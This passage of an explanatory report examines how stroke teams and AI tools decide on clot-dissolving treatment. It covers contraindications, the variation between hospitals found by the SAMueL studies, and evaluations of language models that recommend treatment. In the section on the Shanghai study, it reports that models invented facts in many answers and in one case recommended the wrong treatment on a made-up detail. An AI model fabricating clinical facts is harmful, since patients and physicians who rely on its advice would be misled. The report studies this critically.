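| Absolute contraindication | Bleeding on the scan; a clearly dark area that explains the symptoms; brain or spinal surgery within 14 days; infection of the heart's lining; fewer than 100,000 platelets per cubic millimetre; a torn aortic arch | Do not treat |

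Prabhakaran and colleagues say the table rests on expert opinion and limited data because high-quality data on these conditions are scarce. The colour key describes even the most dangerous band as "unsupported by clinical evidence". This lack of evidence is no reason to ignore the band, since no ethics committee would let researchers test a clot-dissolving drug on people with bleeding in the brain.

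The experts are surer about some contraindications in the last band than others, though. Guideline Central prohibits treatment outright if the scan shows bleeding, but calls it only "likely contraindicated" within 14 days of a serious head injury. For people taking antibody drugs against Alzheimer's disease, it lists the risk as "unknown" and says doctors should avoid thrombolysis. A rule that let software refuse treatment by itself for any absolute contraindication would treat all three as equally certain.

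The cutoffs between bands also look more precise than they are. Brain surgery 13 days ago is an absolute contraindication, but at 15 days it is a relative one, even though the danger can't fall that much in two days. One wrong date in the record could turn a case for discussion into an automatic refusal.

If a patient has not recently taken warfarin or heparin, Guideline Central allows staff to start treatment before the clotting tests come back, provided they stop if the results are abnormal. This instruction suits alteplase better than tenecteplase, because a tenecteplase injection is over long before the laboratory reports.

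In the middle band, the advice is often to consult a particular kind of doctor: an obstetrician for pregnancy, a surgeon for major injury, or a neurosurgeon for brain surgery more than two weeks ago. An emergency physician who taps "approve" on a screen without consulting that specialist satisfies a simple sign-off rule but doesn't follow the advice. Withholding the drug is also a decision. If software silently screened out everyone with a relative contraindication, it would be making a choice that, under the guideline, doctors should make case by case, and nobody would be asked to approve it.

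Some borderline patients look like clear cases because nobody has checked for the problem that makes them borderline. Many older people, for example, have microbleeds, which are tiny old bleeds in the brain that show up on MRI. Prabhakaran and colleagues consider thrombolysis reasonable for people with up to ten microbleeds and uncertain for people with more. They would accept an MRI to count them only if it delayed treatment by ten minutes at most, which they think is unrealistic in routine practice. Between 0.6% and 2.7% of patients have more than ten, so most patients lose nothing by skipping the scan. Software that searches old records in seconds would sometimes find an earlier MRI showing more than ten, making the decision borderline when a hurried doctor would have thought it clear.

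### Patients who arrive late

The 4.5-hour window has exceptions. If a patient wakes up with symptoms, or was last known to be well 4.5 to 9 hours ago, doctors can use perfusion imaging, which maps blood flow through the brain. If the scan shows tissue that is short of blood but still alive, thrombolysis "may be reasonable", according to the guideline.

Much of the evidence comes from EXTEND, a trial that randomised 225 such patients to alteplase or a placebo. Prabhakaran and colleagues report that 35.4% of the patients on alteplase had little or no disability after 90 days, compared with 29.5% on placebo. Symptomatic intracranial haemorrhage (sICH) occurred in 6.2% of patients on alteplase and 0.9% on placebo. For every 100 people treated, about six more recovered well and about five more had a serious bleed.

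The difference in recovery already accounts for harm from bleeding, because the 35.4% excludes patients who bled and ended up disabled. But it counts only good recoveries, so it doesn't change if a bleed kills someone who would otherwise have lived with a moderate disability. Given these results, a patient who most fears death and one who most fears dependence could reasonably choose differently.

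The trial was also small. Each group had about 112 patients, so the bleeding rates correspond to roughly seven people in the drug group and one in the other. The ratio of the two recovery rates was 1.2, which rose to 1.44 after statistical adjustment, with a confidence interval that barely excludes no effect (1.01 to 2.06). A pooled analysis of 414 patients from three trials also found better recovery and more bleeding with the drug.

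About 77% of the people in EXTEND had a blockage in a large artery, which doctors would now usually remove by thrombectomy, a procedure that pulls the clot out through a catheter. In TIMELESS, a later trial, patients got thrombectomy quickly, and adding tenecteplase did not significantly improve their outcomes. In TRACE-III, a Chinese trial in which most patients did not get thrombectomy, 33.0% recovered well with tenecteplase and 24.2% without it. The case for giving the drug to a patient who arrives late may therefore be good at a rural hospital but weak at a city hospital with a catheter team ready.

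### Patients on blood thinners

The woman on apixaban from the opening example has a relative contraindication if she took her tablet. According to Guideline Central, her doctors should weigh the time of her last dose, her kidney function, the severity of the stroke, and whether thrombectomy, a drug-level test or an antidote is available. They should also consider that tests and antidotes can delay thrombolysis, and that an antidote may raise the risk of new clots. Software could find most of these facts in a hospital's records, but not the time of her last dose if nobody wrote it down.

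The largest recent set of results comes from an American stroke registry. *Intravenous Thrombolysis in Patients on Direct Oral Anticoagulants* (Yaghi, Shu and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,702 DOAC users who received thrombolysis with 44,205 who went without it only because of a clotting problem. After adjustment, the treated patients had 35% higher odds of walking independently when they left hospital and 33% higher odds of going home. sICH occurred in 3.5% of the treated patients (confidence interval 3.0 to 4.1%).

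Like other registry figures, the 3.5% covers only patients whom doctors chose to treat. They treated fewer than one in ten, and nobody knows how many of the other 44,205 would have bled if treated. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe an earlier nationwide study in which doctors treated almost the same proportion. About 2,207 of the 22,977 people who had used a DOAC in the past week and arrived in time received thrombolysis. Only 25 of those treated were known to have taken a dose within 48 hours, and this is the group to which the guideline's caution applies.

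Blood measurements from Essen showed that the blood thinner was barely active in 28% of patients who had reportedly taken a recent dose. If doctors are good at identifying these patients, by asking about missed tablets or running a quick test, then such patients could make up most of the tenth who were treated. Another study found less bleeding among patients who had taken a DOAC within 48 hours than among patients not on a DOAC. A blood thinner is unlikely to protect against bleeding, so careful selection is probably at least part of the explanation.

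These figures are therefore a poor argument for automatic treatment. Software that treated every DOAC user because of the 3.5% figure would be applying it to people whom doctors had left out. The registry also doesn't show that doctors left out the right people, and some of the 44,205 may be disabled today because their doctors were too cautious.

### How much stroke teams disagree

Guideline writers mark the cases they find doubtful, but it is harder to find out where stroke teams disagree in practice, because each patient goes to only one hospital. In *What would other emergency stroke teams do?*, Pearn, Allen and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem by modelling the past decisions of every stroke team in England and Wales. Their project is called Stroke Audit Machine Learning (SAMueL).

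In national audit records of 88,928 patients who reached 132 hospitals within four hours of a stroke between 2016 and 2018, the share who received thrombolysis ranged from 7% at one hospital to 49% at another.

Perhaps the first hospital just had patients who were less suited to the drug. To check, the researchers trained a model to predict from ten facts whether a patient would get it. Eight described the patient: age, stroke severity, earlier disability, stroke type, use of blood thinners, time from onset to arrival, whether the onset time was precise or estimated, and whether the stroke began during sleep. The other two were the hospital's identity and the time from arrival to scan. The model correctly predicted doctors' decisions for 85% of patients, but that figure doesn't measure whether the decisions were right.

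The researchers then used a method called SHAP to measure how much each fact had raised or lowered a prediction. SAMueL's web summary of *What would other emergency stroke teams do?* compares this to measuring a player's worth in a pub quiz, which is how much the team's score changes when she joins, averaged over every possible combination of teammates. Here the players are the ten facts. One of those facts is the hospital, so each stroke team gets a score for its readiness to treat, separate from the scores for its patients' age, severity and so on.

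The odds of treatment differed 13-fold between the most reluctant team and the most willing one. A patient with a 20% chance of treatment at one hospital would have about a 76% chance at another where the odds were 13 times higher.

In a second, simpler test, the researchers trained the model on all but 10,000 patients, then used it to predict how many of those 10,000 would be treated at each of the 132 hospitals, changing only the hospital's name in their records. With identical patients, the hospitals' predicted treatment rates ranged from 10% to 45%, barely narrower than the range with their own patients.

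Across hospitals, patient characteristics alone explained 36% of the variation in treatment rates. The hospital's identity and scan times explained 74%, and all these factors together explained 95%. The first two figures overlap, so they add up to more than the third. Teams at busier hospitals were only slightly readier to treat, as were teams that moved faster from scan to injection.

NIHR Evidence, a British service that summarises health research, describes interviews with 19 doctors in an earlier part of the project. Those at hospitals that used the drug least said their patients were different, while those at hospitals that used it most credited their well-organised stroke pathway. In the model, differences between patients explain some of the first group's low rates, but not nearly all.

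The audit doesn't record everything a doctor knows, however. If one hospital sees more people with recent operations and the model lacks that information, the hospital will look reluctant even when its doctors had good reasons not to treat. For "ideal" patients, with a moderate to severe stroke, a known onset time, a quick scan and no complicating factors among the ten facts, the model predicted that hospitals would treat 99% on average, but they actually treated 89%. Some of the untreated patients presumably had a recent operation or refused the drug, while others may have met a slow or mistaken team. Software with only those ten facts would have proposed the drug for nearly all the ideal patients, and a physician with more information would have been right to stop some of those proposals.

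### The clear patient and the contentious patient

The SAMueL researchers also created hypothetical patients and used the model to predict what each team would do. The first patient was a 72-year-old man with a blocked artery, an NIHSS of 15 and no disability before the stroke. He arrived an hour after the stroke began, was scanned 15 minutes later and took no blood thinner. His time of onset was known precisely. The researchers then changed one or two of these details.

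| Patient | NIHSS | Onset time | Teams expected to treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 15 | Precise | 131 of 132 |
| Milder stroke | 5 | Precise | 95% |
| Uncertain time | 15 | Estimated | 87% |
| Contentious | 5 | Estimated | 35% |

In the last row, 65% of teams would refuse the patient when he has both the milder stroke and the uncertain time. This is surprising at first, because only 5% would refuse him for the milder stroke alone and 13% for the uncertain time alone, which add up to 18%.

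Two doubts together can change a decision that neither would change alone, because each lowers the odds that a team will treat. Suppose the odds are 9 to 1, a 90% chance, for a patient with neither doubt. In the model, an estimated onset time cuts the odds to about a third of their value, and suppose for illustration that a milder stroke cuts them to a quarter. The odds are then 3 to 1 with only the uncertain time and 2.25 to 1 with only the milder stroke, so the team would probably treat in either case. With both doubts, the odds fall to 0.75 to 1, a 43% chance, and the team probably would not treat.

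The American table lists neither doubt as a contraindication. A stroke with an NIHSS of 5 can easily be disabling, and the time the patient was last known to be well can be used when the precise onset time is unknown. A rule that required a physician's approval only for listed relative contraindications would classify the contentious patient as routine, although two-thirds of the teams would have refused him the drug.

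This comparison calls for caution because the British teams made their decisions about ten years ago, before the 2026 American guideline. The ten facts included the severity score but not whether the symptoms were disabling, so some teams may have pictured a rather different patient with an NIHSS of 5. Still, NIHR Evidence reports that the researchers saw little sign of change in practice since then, and a fuller record seems very unlikely to bring 35% close to 100%.

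Blood thinners also had a large effect, cutting the odds of treatment to a fifth. A patient who would otherwise have an 80% chance of getting the clot-dissolving drug would have about a 44% chance if they took a blood thinner. The model included only whether patients took a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat, not when they last took it, which is what the doctors of the woman on apixaban most want to know.

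Disagreement between teams is a practical measure of how borderline a case is. A case is clear if 131 of 132 teams would treat the patient, or if almost none would, as with a stroke caused by bleeding, for which the model put the chance of treatment near zero. The closer the teams are to an even split, the more the patient's treatment depends on who is on duty.

Borderline decisions could also be settled by majority vote. Allen, James and colleagues modelled what would happen if every hospital followed the majority vote of a benchmark group, the hospitals for this group being chosen from those that used thrombolysis most (*Use of Clinical Pathway Simulation and Machine Learning to Identify Key Levers*, 2022). Together with faster treatment and better records of onset times, this would have raised the national treatment rate from 12% to 18%. But using the hospitals most willing to treat as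 the standard assumes that their willingness is good for patients.

### Outcomes at hospitals readier to treat

The follow-up project, SAMueL-2, tested that assumption in *A machine learning study of the effect of thrombolysis on outcome* (Pearn, Allen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used records of 168,347 people with ischaemic stroke at 118 hospitals between 2016 and 2021, of whom 34,831 had received thrombolysis. They trained models to predict how disabled each person would be on leaving hospital. They then estimated what the drug had done for treated patients by changing their records to show no treatment.

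Thrombolysis in everyday practice appeared to work about as well as in the trials. If a patient could be treated at the moment of the stroke, the odds of an excellent recovery would be 2.5 times higher, compared with 2.0 in the pooled trials. The benefit shrank with delay and reached zero at about five and a half hours. The researchers extrapolated that end point from a line fitted only to patients treated within five hours.

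When treatment began more than about 155 minutes after onset, the drug typically reduced survival, even though it still increased the number of people who left hospital with moderate disability or better. If this is right, some patients well inside the 4.5-hour window face the same trade-off as the late arrivals in EXTEND, between a better chance of independence and a somewhat higher risk of death. But these are observational data, and doctors may have treated later patients for reasons missing from the records.

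The study provides little evidence about treating patients like the woman on apixaban. Only about 1% of the registry patients who got thrombolysis were taking a DOAC such as apixaban for an irregular heartbeat, compared with 8% of those who did not.

The project's synopsis, *Stroke Audit Machine Learning (SAMueL-2)* (2024), reports that teams more willing to use thrombolysis are predicted to produce better outcomes across all their patients. It adds that the benefit varies from patient to patient in ways that a simple label for the drug does not fully capture. PenARC's *SAMueL 2*, a short account by the regional research body behind the project, reports that six English hospitals raised their treatment rate from 9.7% to 14.5% after NHS England paid for improvements. The higher rate does not prove that patients there did better.

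The evidence suggests that the reluctant hospitals are generally too reluctant, but that doesn't mean every borderline patient should get the drug. If a readier team treats 100 extra people, and 20 recover better because of it while 5 do worse, its overall results improve, but it still can't tell in advance which five will be harmed. Hospitals also differ in how early they discharge patients, how good their stroke units are and how they score disability. Pearn and colleagues could not separate these influences, so comparisons of outcomes between hospitals remain fairly rough.

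### The habits behind an approval

Suppose an AI system proposes thrombolysis for the contentious patient, and one physician at each of the 132 hospitals must approve or refuse it. If each physician decides as their hospital's team did in the model, about 46 would approve and 86 would refuse. Whether the patient is treated would then depend on which hospital the ambulance goes to, even though the AI, the patient and the rule are the same everywhere.

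The hospital a patient is taken to already affects treatment today, so this variation doesn't show that sign-off makes things worse. But it does make a physician's refusal weaker evidence that the machine was wrong. At a reluctant hospital, the refusal may only reflect that physicians there don't usually treat such patients, and if SAMueL-2 is right, some of those patients lose independence that treatment would have preserved. An approval at an eager hospital is open to the same doubt, particularly for mild strokes, where PRISMS found no benefit.

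Software that decided without a physician would still reproduce hospitals' treatment habits. Software trained on one hospital's decisions learns that hospital's threshold, and software trained on decisions from all 132 hospitals learns a blend of their thresholds. If its makers train it on the benchmark group, it learns from the hospitals readiest to give the drugs. Somebody has to decide how much risk of bleeding is acceptable for a given chance of recovery. Patients are better off if the hospital decides this openly, in advance and with its results in view, than if each duty physician decides it alone during an emergency.

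A physician can help more when someone nearby can resolve the doubt. She can ask the neighbour who last saw the patient the teams disagree about when he was still well, and perhaps replace an estimated time with a precise one. In the model, knowing the precise time raises the share of teams willing to treat him from 35% to 95%. She can also ask another patient about her job and learn that she is an interpreter. If the physician adds only a different feeling about risk, the decision depends mostly on which hospital the patient is in. Physicians could record the deciding fact on the sign-off form, so that the hospital could later tell whether they had found new information or followed their usual practice.

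## How well AI makes the clot-dissolving decision

To decide whether to give the woman on apixaban a clot-dissolving drug, the stroke team needs to know what her scan shows, whether the guideline allows the drug, how likely she is to bleed, and how much the drug would help her. Researchers have mostly tested AI on one of these questions at a time.

| Task | Question | What would show that the answer was right |
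|---|---|---|
| Reading the scan | Is there bleeding or a blocked artery? | A second, careful reading |
| Checking eligibility | Does the guideline allow the drug? | The guideline, applied to complete facts |
| Predicting bleeding | How likely is sICH if she gets the drug? | Bleeding rates among many similar treated patients |
| Estimating benefit | How much better would she do with the drug than without it? | A randomised comparison of many similar patients |

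The answers further down the table are harder to check. A second radiologist can reread the patient's scan the next morning, but if she gets the drug, nobody can observe how she would have been three months later without it.

The team also learns little about the other tasks when software succeeds at one. Software may correctly find no bleeding on her scan, but the team still won't know whether she took her tablet. It may also apply the guideline correctly and conclude that she has a relative contraindication, but her doctor would still have to decide whether to give the clot-dissolving drug.

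### Reading the scan

Software now finds blocked arteries about as well as radiologists do in their routine reports. *Commercial AI Model Diagnostic Accuracy for Intracranial Large- and Medium-Vessel Occlusion* (Andersson, Hansen and Wassélius, 2026) tested one product on 3,031 CT angiograms, scans that use injected dye to show the arteries. The software found 92.8% of blockages in large arteries, and the radiologists' reports identified 87.0%. For medium-sized arteries, the rates were 76.1% and 79.2%. Neither difference was statistically significant. In 42 scans, the software found blockages that radiologists had missed. It also raised 11 false alarms and gave no valid result for 7.5% of scans. The researchers reread only the scans that the software or a radiologist had flagged, so they didn't count blockages that both missed, and the true detection rates are probably somewhat lower.

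AI is worse at finding blockages in smaller arterial branches. *AI Stroke Tools Miss Half of Distal Occlusions* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 31 reports covering 15,708 patients. AI found 91.6% of blockages in the main trunks but only 52.7% of those further out, although the evidence on the smaller branches was very uncertain. If a doctor thinks there is a 50% chance of a blockage in a smaller branch, a negative result from the software lowers it only to about 33%.

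Doctors can give the drug without seeing the clot, so a missed blockage doesn't by itself lead to the wrong decision. It does harm if a doctor takes "no blockage found" to mean "no stroke". That mistake could be serious for patients with clots in small branches, which catheters cannot easily reach, because the drug may be their main chance of restoring blood flow.

*Meta-Analysis Reveals Mixed Results on Adjunctive AI for Non-Contrast CT Detection* (Hall, 2025) reports that AI helped detect ischaemic stroke on plain CT across 38 studies. Many had a high risk of bias and did not test the AI on outside data.

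Software that helps doctors read scans better may also leave the rest of their judgement unchanged. In *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography*, 21 British clinicians read 20 cases with and without software. The software helped them find blocked large arteries more accurately, quickly and confidently, but it did not significantly change their diagnoses.

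### A language model that chooses the treatment

*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Shanghai, is the most detailed test of AI on the treatment decision itself. It gave language models the written records of real patients and asked which treatment each patient should get. The models received the radiologist's report instead of the scan, so the study did not test scan reading.

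The researchers first asked the models directly, then added a framework of three components they call agents. One condenses a long record into a structured summary. Another takes the model through four reasoning steps that neurologists, emergency physicians and interventional radiologists helped derive from the guidelines. The last makes the model choose between thrombolysis, thrombectomy, standard medical treatment and "not an ischaemic stroke".

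The cases included 1,055 past patients from one hospital, 721 from another and 144 published case reports, most of them difficult. Across the pooled cases, the framework raised the accuracy of the best model, DeepSeek-R1, from 68.5% to 83.0%, and that of the weakest from 46.4% to 54.1%. On the difficult case reports, the best result was 75.0%. When the researchers tested the components separately, the reasoning steps added about six percentage points, the fixed choices about four and the summaries less than one.

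The 83% figure is weaker evidence about thrombolysis decisions than it seems. About half of the patients had received standard medical treatment, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored about 50%. Only about 15% had received thrombolysis alone, so a program could have got all of them wrong and still scored 85%. The study counted patients who had both the drug and thrombectomy under thrombectomy, and the models could not choose both, so the results don't show whether a model would have given those patients the drug. At each hospital, the median time since symptoms began was six hours, so at least half of the patients were already past the standard window for thrombolysis.

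Yan and colleagues also checked the models' answers for dangerous content. Averaged over the models, the framework cut the share of answers with an invented statement from 33.6% to 20.6%, and the share with an omission from 38.5% to 24.5%. Ratings of clinical safety rose from 3.70 to 4.01 out of 5. DeepSeek-R1 did better than average, but 10.9% of its answers contained an invention and 14.7% an omission. In one case, a model identified the relevant details but recommended the wrong treatment because of something it had made up.

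The researchers think such error rates may be acceptable when a physician makes the final decision. They are much harder to justify in software that acts alone. Some omissions are harmless, but others might leave out the apixaban. The main article does not report how many patients the framework wrongly recommended for thrombolysis or wrongly advised against treating with it. A hospital would need those numbers most.

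The team then tested whether DeepSeek-R1's advice helped physicians. Twelve physicians, from juniors to experts, judged the cases of 161 new patients, some with the advice and some without. A judgment counted as correct if it matched the hospital team's final decision. Accuracy was 88.6% with the advice and 73.1% without it.

| Physicians | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Junior, not stroke specialists | 60.0% | 84.6% |
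| Senior, not stroke specialists | 66.7% | 85.0% |
| Junior stroke specialists | 66.7% | 83.3% |

The expert specialists did not improve significantly, probably because they had less room to.

These gains are large, but it is unclear how many decisions they are based on. According to the article, one physician judged each case once, which would give 161 decisions. The reported odds ratio is 2.86, with a confidence interval of 2.27 to 3.60, which is far too narrow for 161 decisions. An interval that narrow would fit about 1,900 decisions, as if all twelve physicians had judged every patient.

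With the advice, the non-specialists were about as accurate as the framework had been alone on the earlier cases, as expected if they mostly accepted its proposals. That could still be an improvement at a small hospital with no stroke specialist, but a physician who accepts nearly every proposal adds little as a check on the framework.

### Earlier tests in Haifa and Beijing

*GPT-4 as a Clinical Decision Support Tool in Ischemic Stroke Management* (Shmilovitch, Katson and colleagues, 2025) tested an older model on 100 consecutive patients at Rambam hospital in Haifa, Israel. Most had an NIHSS of at least 5 and reached the scanner within five hours, so the drug was an option for more of them than in Shanghai. GPT-4 scored each treatment from 1 to 7, five times per patient, and the researchers averaged the scores. They compared the result with what the hospital had done and with what a stroke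 specialist, who did not know the outcomes, would have done.

GPT-4 disagreed with the hospital on whether to treat at all, by drug or catheter, in 22 cases, and with the specialist in 20. The hospital and the specialist disagreed with each other in 18 cases, and in those GPT-4 had to disagree with one of them. By these totals, it disagreed with both in 12 of the other 82 cases. GPT-4 therefore matched each of them almost as often as they matched each other.

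GPT-4 did less well on the clot-dissolving drug. It recommended the drug for 35 of the 41 patients to whom the specialist would have given it, but also for 11 of the 59 to whom the specialist would not have. In a small group of harder cases, 17 patients who did not fit the treatment guidelines exactly, GPT-4 disagreed with the hospital on 7 (41%), compared with 15 of the other 83 (18%). Its scores for the harder cases also varied more from one attempt to the next.

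In *Stroke Diagnosis and Prediction Tool Using ChatGLM*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Chinese language model on records from one Beijing hospital. They scored its answers against whether each patient had received thrombolysis. The model matched 89.4% of these decisions in the validation data, but only 60% for patients who came to the same hospital in another period, and about 82% at a second hospital.

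Even the 82% accuracy is unimpressive. The sensitivity and specificity that Song and colleagues report imply that about one in six of those patients received the drug, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 83% of the time, and roughly 90% of the time for the other period at the first hospital. The failure may come from the training data, in which two-thirds of the people with ischaemic stroke had received the drug, so training favoured the answer "yes".

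All of these models are well behind the best ones available in December 2026. A current model would very likely score higher, but researchers would still have to decide what standard to score it against.

### Whose answer counts as correct

In the SAMueL model of English and Welsh hospitals, 35% of stroke teams would give the drug to a patient with a milder stroke and an uncertain onset time. If researchers treat the decision of whichever hospital he reached as correct, a system that advises against the drug will be scored as right 65% of the time. A system can score higher on such patients only if it has learned each hospital's habits, and the score does not measure whether the drug would help the patient.

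Yan and colleagues had two senior clinicians check that each recorded treatment followed the guidelines. The clinicians discussed doubtful cases and decided whether to include them. This makes the answers more reliable, but it may remove the patients physicians disagree about. The study also left out people with incomplete information, so it might have excluded the woman on apixaban, because nobody knows when she took her last dose.

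Another option is to judge the AI against the guideline itself. The review *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)* cites a study by Dymm and Goldenholz in which GPT-4o, given a structured prompt, followed the guideline in all of its thrombolysis decisions. This is desirable when a patient has an absolute contraindication, but the guideline gives no answer to match when the contraindication is relative.

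The Rambam specialist reread the 20 cases where he or she had disagreed with GPT-4, this time with the model's explanations. The specialist now preferred GPT-4's answer in three cases and found it acceptable in two more, so he or she no longer considered a quarter of the apparent errors to be errors. Others were clear mistakes. In one case, GPT-4 linked a narrowed artery in the right side of the brain to weakness on the right side of the body, although each side of the brain mainly controls the opposite side of the body. In another, a man with throat cancer and cognitive decline qualified for treatment under the guideline, but the specialist would not have treated him because he was receiving palliative care. An accuracy score counts both cases equally as errors, although the second was a disagreement about how much the patient would benefit from treatment.

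Researchers could evaluate the AI more fairly by having several physicians judge each case independently and reporting its results separately for cases where the physicians disagree. When the physicians are evenly split, researchers can still check whether the AI got the facts right, but they need patient outcomes to learn which choice was better.

### Predicting bleeding

None of these three language-model studies tested predictions of bleeding after thrombolysis. Shmilovitch and colleagues tested GPT-4's predictions of death within 90 days. GPT-4 ranked the patients well, and 10 of the 13 who died were among the 25 it rated most at risk. But it overestimated the risk of death, which it put at about 35% on average (55.1% for those who died and 31.5% for those who survived), when only 13% died. Predictions of bleeding could have the same problem.

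A ranking like this can show a doctor which patients are sickest. But the doctor needs a realistic probability to weigh the risk of a bleed against the chance of a better recovery. If software overstated the risk of sICH as much as GPT-4 overstated the risk of death, doctors who relied on it would withhold the drug from people it would help.

sICH is also rare, so most warnings would be false alarms. Imagine software that flags 80% of the patients who would bleed and clears 80% of those who would not. If 35 in every 1,000 treated patients have sICH, about the rate in the American registry of DOAC users, the software would flag 28 patients who would bleed and 193 who would not. Doctors who refused the drug to everyone flagged would prevent at most 28 bleeds and leave 193 other people untreated.

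### Estimating one patient's benefit

Predicting how well a patient will recover is different from predicting how much the drug will help, because a young person with a mild stroke may recover well with or without it. An individual treatment-effect model therefore predicts the patient's chance of a good recovery with the drug and without it, then subtracts the second from the first. If the chances are 45% and 35%, the estimated benefit is 10 percentage points.

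Hospital records can mislead a model trained on them because doctors choose whom to treat. *Estimating Individualized Treatment Effects in Acute Ischemic Stroke with Causal Transformation Models* (Herzog, Dürr and colleagues, 2026) studied thrombectomy using records of 1,803 patients from five European centres. Randomised trials have shown that thrombectomy helps, yet in these records 52.6% of patients who had it recovered well, compared with 60.7% of those who did not. The treated patients had much worse strokes to begin with, with a median severity score (NIHSS) of 14 against 5.

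Researchers can adjust for severity because it is in the records, but not for facts that nobody wrote down. If doctors gave thrombolysis mainly to DOAC users who had probably missed a tablet, but recorded only that these patients were on a DOAC, a model trained on those records would underestimate the bleeding risk for a patient who had taken her tablet that morning.

Herzog and colleagues built a model on their assumptions about which facts influence which others, trained it on 1,275 of the patients with more severe strokes, and compared its predictions with the results of MR CLEAN, a randomised trial. The model estimated that thrombectomy increased the share of patients who recovered well by an average of 10.8 percentage points, close to the trial's 13.5. But the probabilities behind that estimate were much less accurate. For example, the model predicted that 38.3% of patients would recover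 well without thrombectomy, but only 19.1% did in the trial. The model also assumed that thrombectomy improves everyone's odds by the same factor, so it could not have identified a patient whom the procedure would harm.

Randomised data avoid the bias that arises when doctors choose whom to treat, but individual benefit remains hard to estimate. Herzog, Bühler and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome prediction and individualized treatment effect estimation*, trained models on 449 patients from the randomised MR CLEAN trial. The models predicted recovery moderately well, with an AUC of up to about 0.74. The researchers also tested whether the models could predict benefit from treatment. They paired treated patients with similar untreated ones and checked whether the pairs with more predicted benefit benefited more. The models scored about 0.55 on this measure, where 0.5 is no better than chance,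 and the confidence intervals generally included 0.5.

### Whether patients do better

*Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports GOLDEN BRIDGE II, a large randomised trial of AI decision support in stroke. The trial compared 38 Chinese hospitals that received a support system with 39 that provided usual care. The system analysed scans, classified the causes of strokes and recommended treatments. Among the 21,603 patients, 2.9% in the hospitals with the system had a new stroke or heart attack or died of vascular causes within three months, compared with 3.9% in the others (hazard ratio 0.74, confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). The advantage remained after a year. Disability, deaths from all causes and bleeding did not differ significantly between the two groups.

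The trial is good evidence that software can improve stroke care, but it did not test who should get thrombolysis. Patients could enter up to seven days after their symptoms began, long after the window for the drug closes. BMJ Group reports that the researchers see the system as a tool for managing patients in hospital and preventing further strokes, which fits the results. *Infarct volume versus NIHSS score for ischemic and bleeding risk stratification*, which reuses the trial's data, notes that the trial did not systematically record bleeding into damaged brain tissue. The lack of a difference in overall bleeding is therefore little reassurance about thrombolysis.

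AI imaging tools often save time, but it is less clear that patients recover better. In a randomised trial of 243 thrombectomy patients described in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, automatic detection of blocked arteries and secure team messaging brought treatment forward by 11 minutes. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* found a time saving of 21 minutes at primary stroke centres but no significant difference in clinical outcomes.

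Mann (2026), in *AI Tools Show Limited Impact on Stroke Outcomes at Already-Optimized Centers*, describes a study from Northwell Health in New York, presented at the RSNA radiology meeting in December 2026. The study compared 205 stroke patients from 2014 to 2018, before the hospital introduced AI tools, with 671 from 2021 to 2024, after it had introduced them. The two groups did not differ significantly in the time from imaging to treatment or in where patients went after leaving hospital. Maria Sanmartin, who led the study, points out that the centre was already fast, and expects hospitals with fewer specialists to gain more. Other changes in stroke care between the two periods could also have hidden an effect.

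*A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care* found no published prospective trial of language models supporting stroke decisions. The physician study by Yan and colleagues appeared later, but it used written cases and did not measure patient outcomes.

### What a trial would have to show

*Real-time prospective (shadow mode) validation of an AI-based clinical decision support system* (Rubiera, Bendszus and colleagues, 2026) describes a study closer to real emergencies. At hospitals in Barcelona, Heidelberg and Jerusalem, a researcher follows the stroke team and enters each patient's details into an app. The app predicts how disabled the patient would be three months later with thrombolysis, thrombectomy, both or neither, and the treating physicians never see the predictions. The researchers plan to include 200 patients and analyse the uncertain cases separately.

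The app will move on to a trial that affects care only if it meets several targets, including a median time from arrival to prediction of at most 25 minutes and an AUC of at least 0.75. These are sensible tests of whether the app is usable and can predict recovery, but the models trained on MR CLEAN could barely identify who would benefit from treatment even though they came close to that AUC.

A trial of AI thrombolysis decisions would have to compare patients whose treatment follows the AI's decision with patients under usual care. Disability after three months is a good main outcome because it already reflects most of the harm from bleeding. Researchers would also need to report symptomatic intracranial hemorrhage (sICH), deaths, door-to-needle time and how many patients should have received the drug but didn't. To find out whether sign-off helps, they would have to compare the AI's decisions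 with and without a physician's approval.

The researchers would also have to report the results for borderline patients separately. If a system decides correctly for 98% of 900 clear patients and 60% of 100 borderline ones, its overall accuracy is 94%. A hospital that saw only this figure might let the system decide for everyone. The researchers should define "borderline" before the trial starts, or they could later pick whichever definition makes the system look best.

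Such a trial could need to be very large, because the AI and the physicians would agree about many patients, and choosing between them changes treatment only when they disagree. If they disagreed about one in five borderline patients, and following the AI in those cases raised the chance of a good recovery from 33% to 43%, the gain across all borderline patients would be only 2 percentage points. A trial would need roughly 17,600 borderline patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain. It would need only about 730 if the physician and the AI each decided first and researchers randomised only the patients on whom they disagreed.

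Researchers could not randomise every disagreement, though. If a physician notices that a patient has a fresh head wound that is missing from the record, chance should not decide whether that patient gets the drug. The researchers should exclude such patients from randomisation but still count them, because they are the people sign-off is most likely to protect.

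## Weighing the value of a physician's check against the cost of waiting

A physician who notices a fresh head wound can stop a dangerous injection. She may also take five minutes to answer, or refuse a drug that the patient needed. Whether a hospital should require her approval depends on how likely each of these outcomes is and how much it would help or harm the patient. A hospital can calculate this with a method much like one that doctors worked out in 1980 for deciding when to treat.

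### The treatment threshold

Doctors often have to choose a treatment before they are sure what is wrong. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out how sure they need to be. Let B be what treatment gains for a patient who has the disease, and H what it costs a patient who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile if the probability of disease is higher than

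H ÷ (B + H)

Suppose treatment adds 200 days of healthy life for a patient with the disease and takes 400 days from a patient without it. The threshold for treating is then 400 ÷ 600, or about 67%. At that probability, on average, two of every three patients treated gain 200 days each and the third loses 400, so the gains and losses cancel out.

Pauker and Kassirer added two more thresholds for cases where a test is available. The doctor should test only when the probability of disease falls between them. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. The width of the range depends on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

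A physician's approval resembles a test of this kind. It takes time, stops some bad proposals and also stops some good ones.

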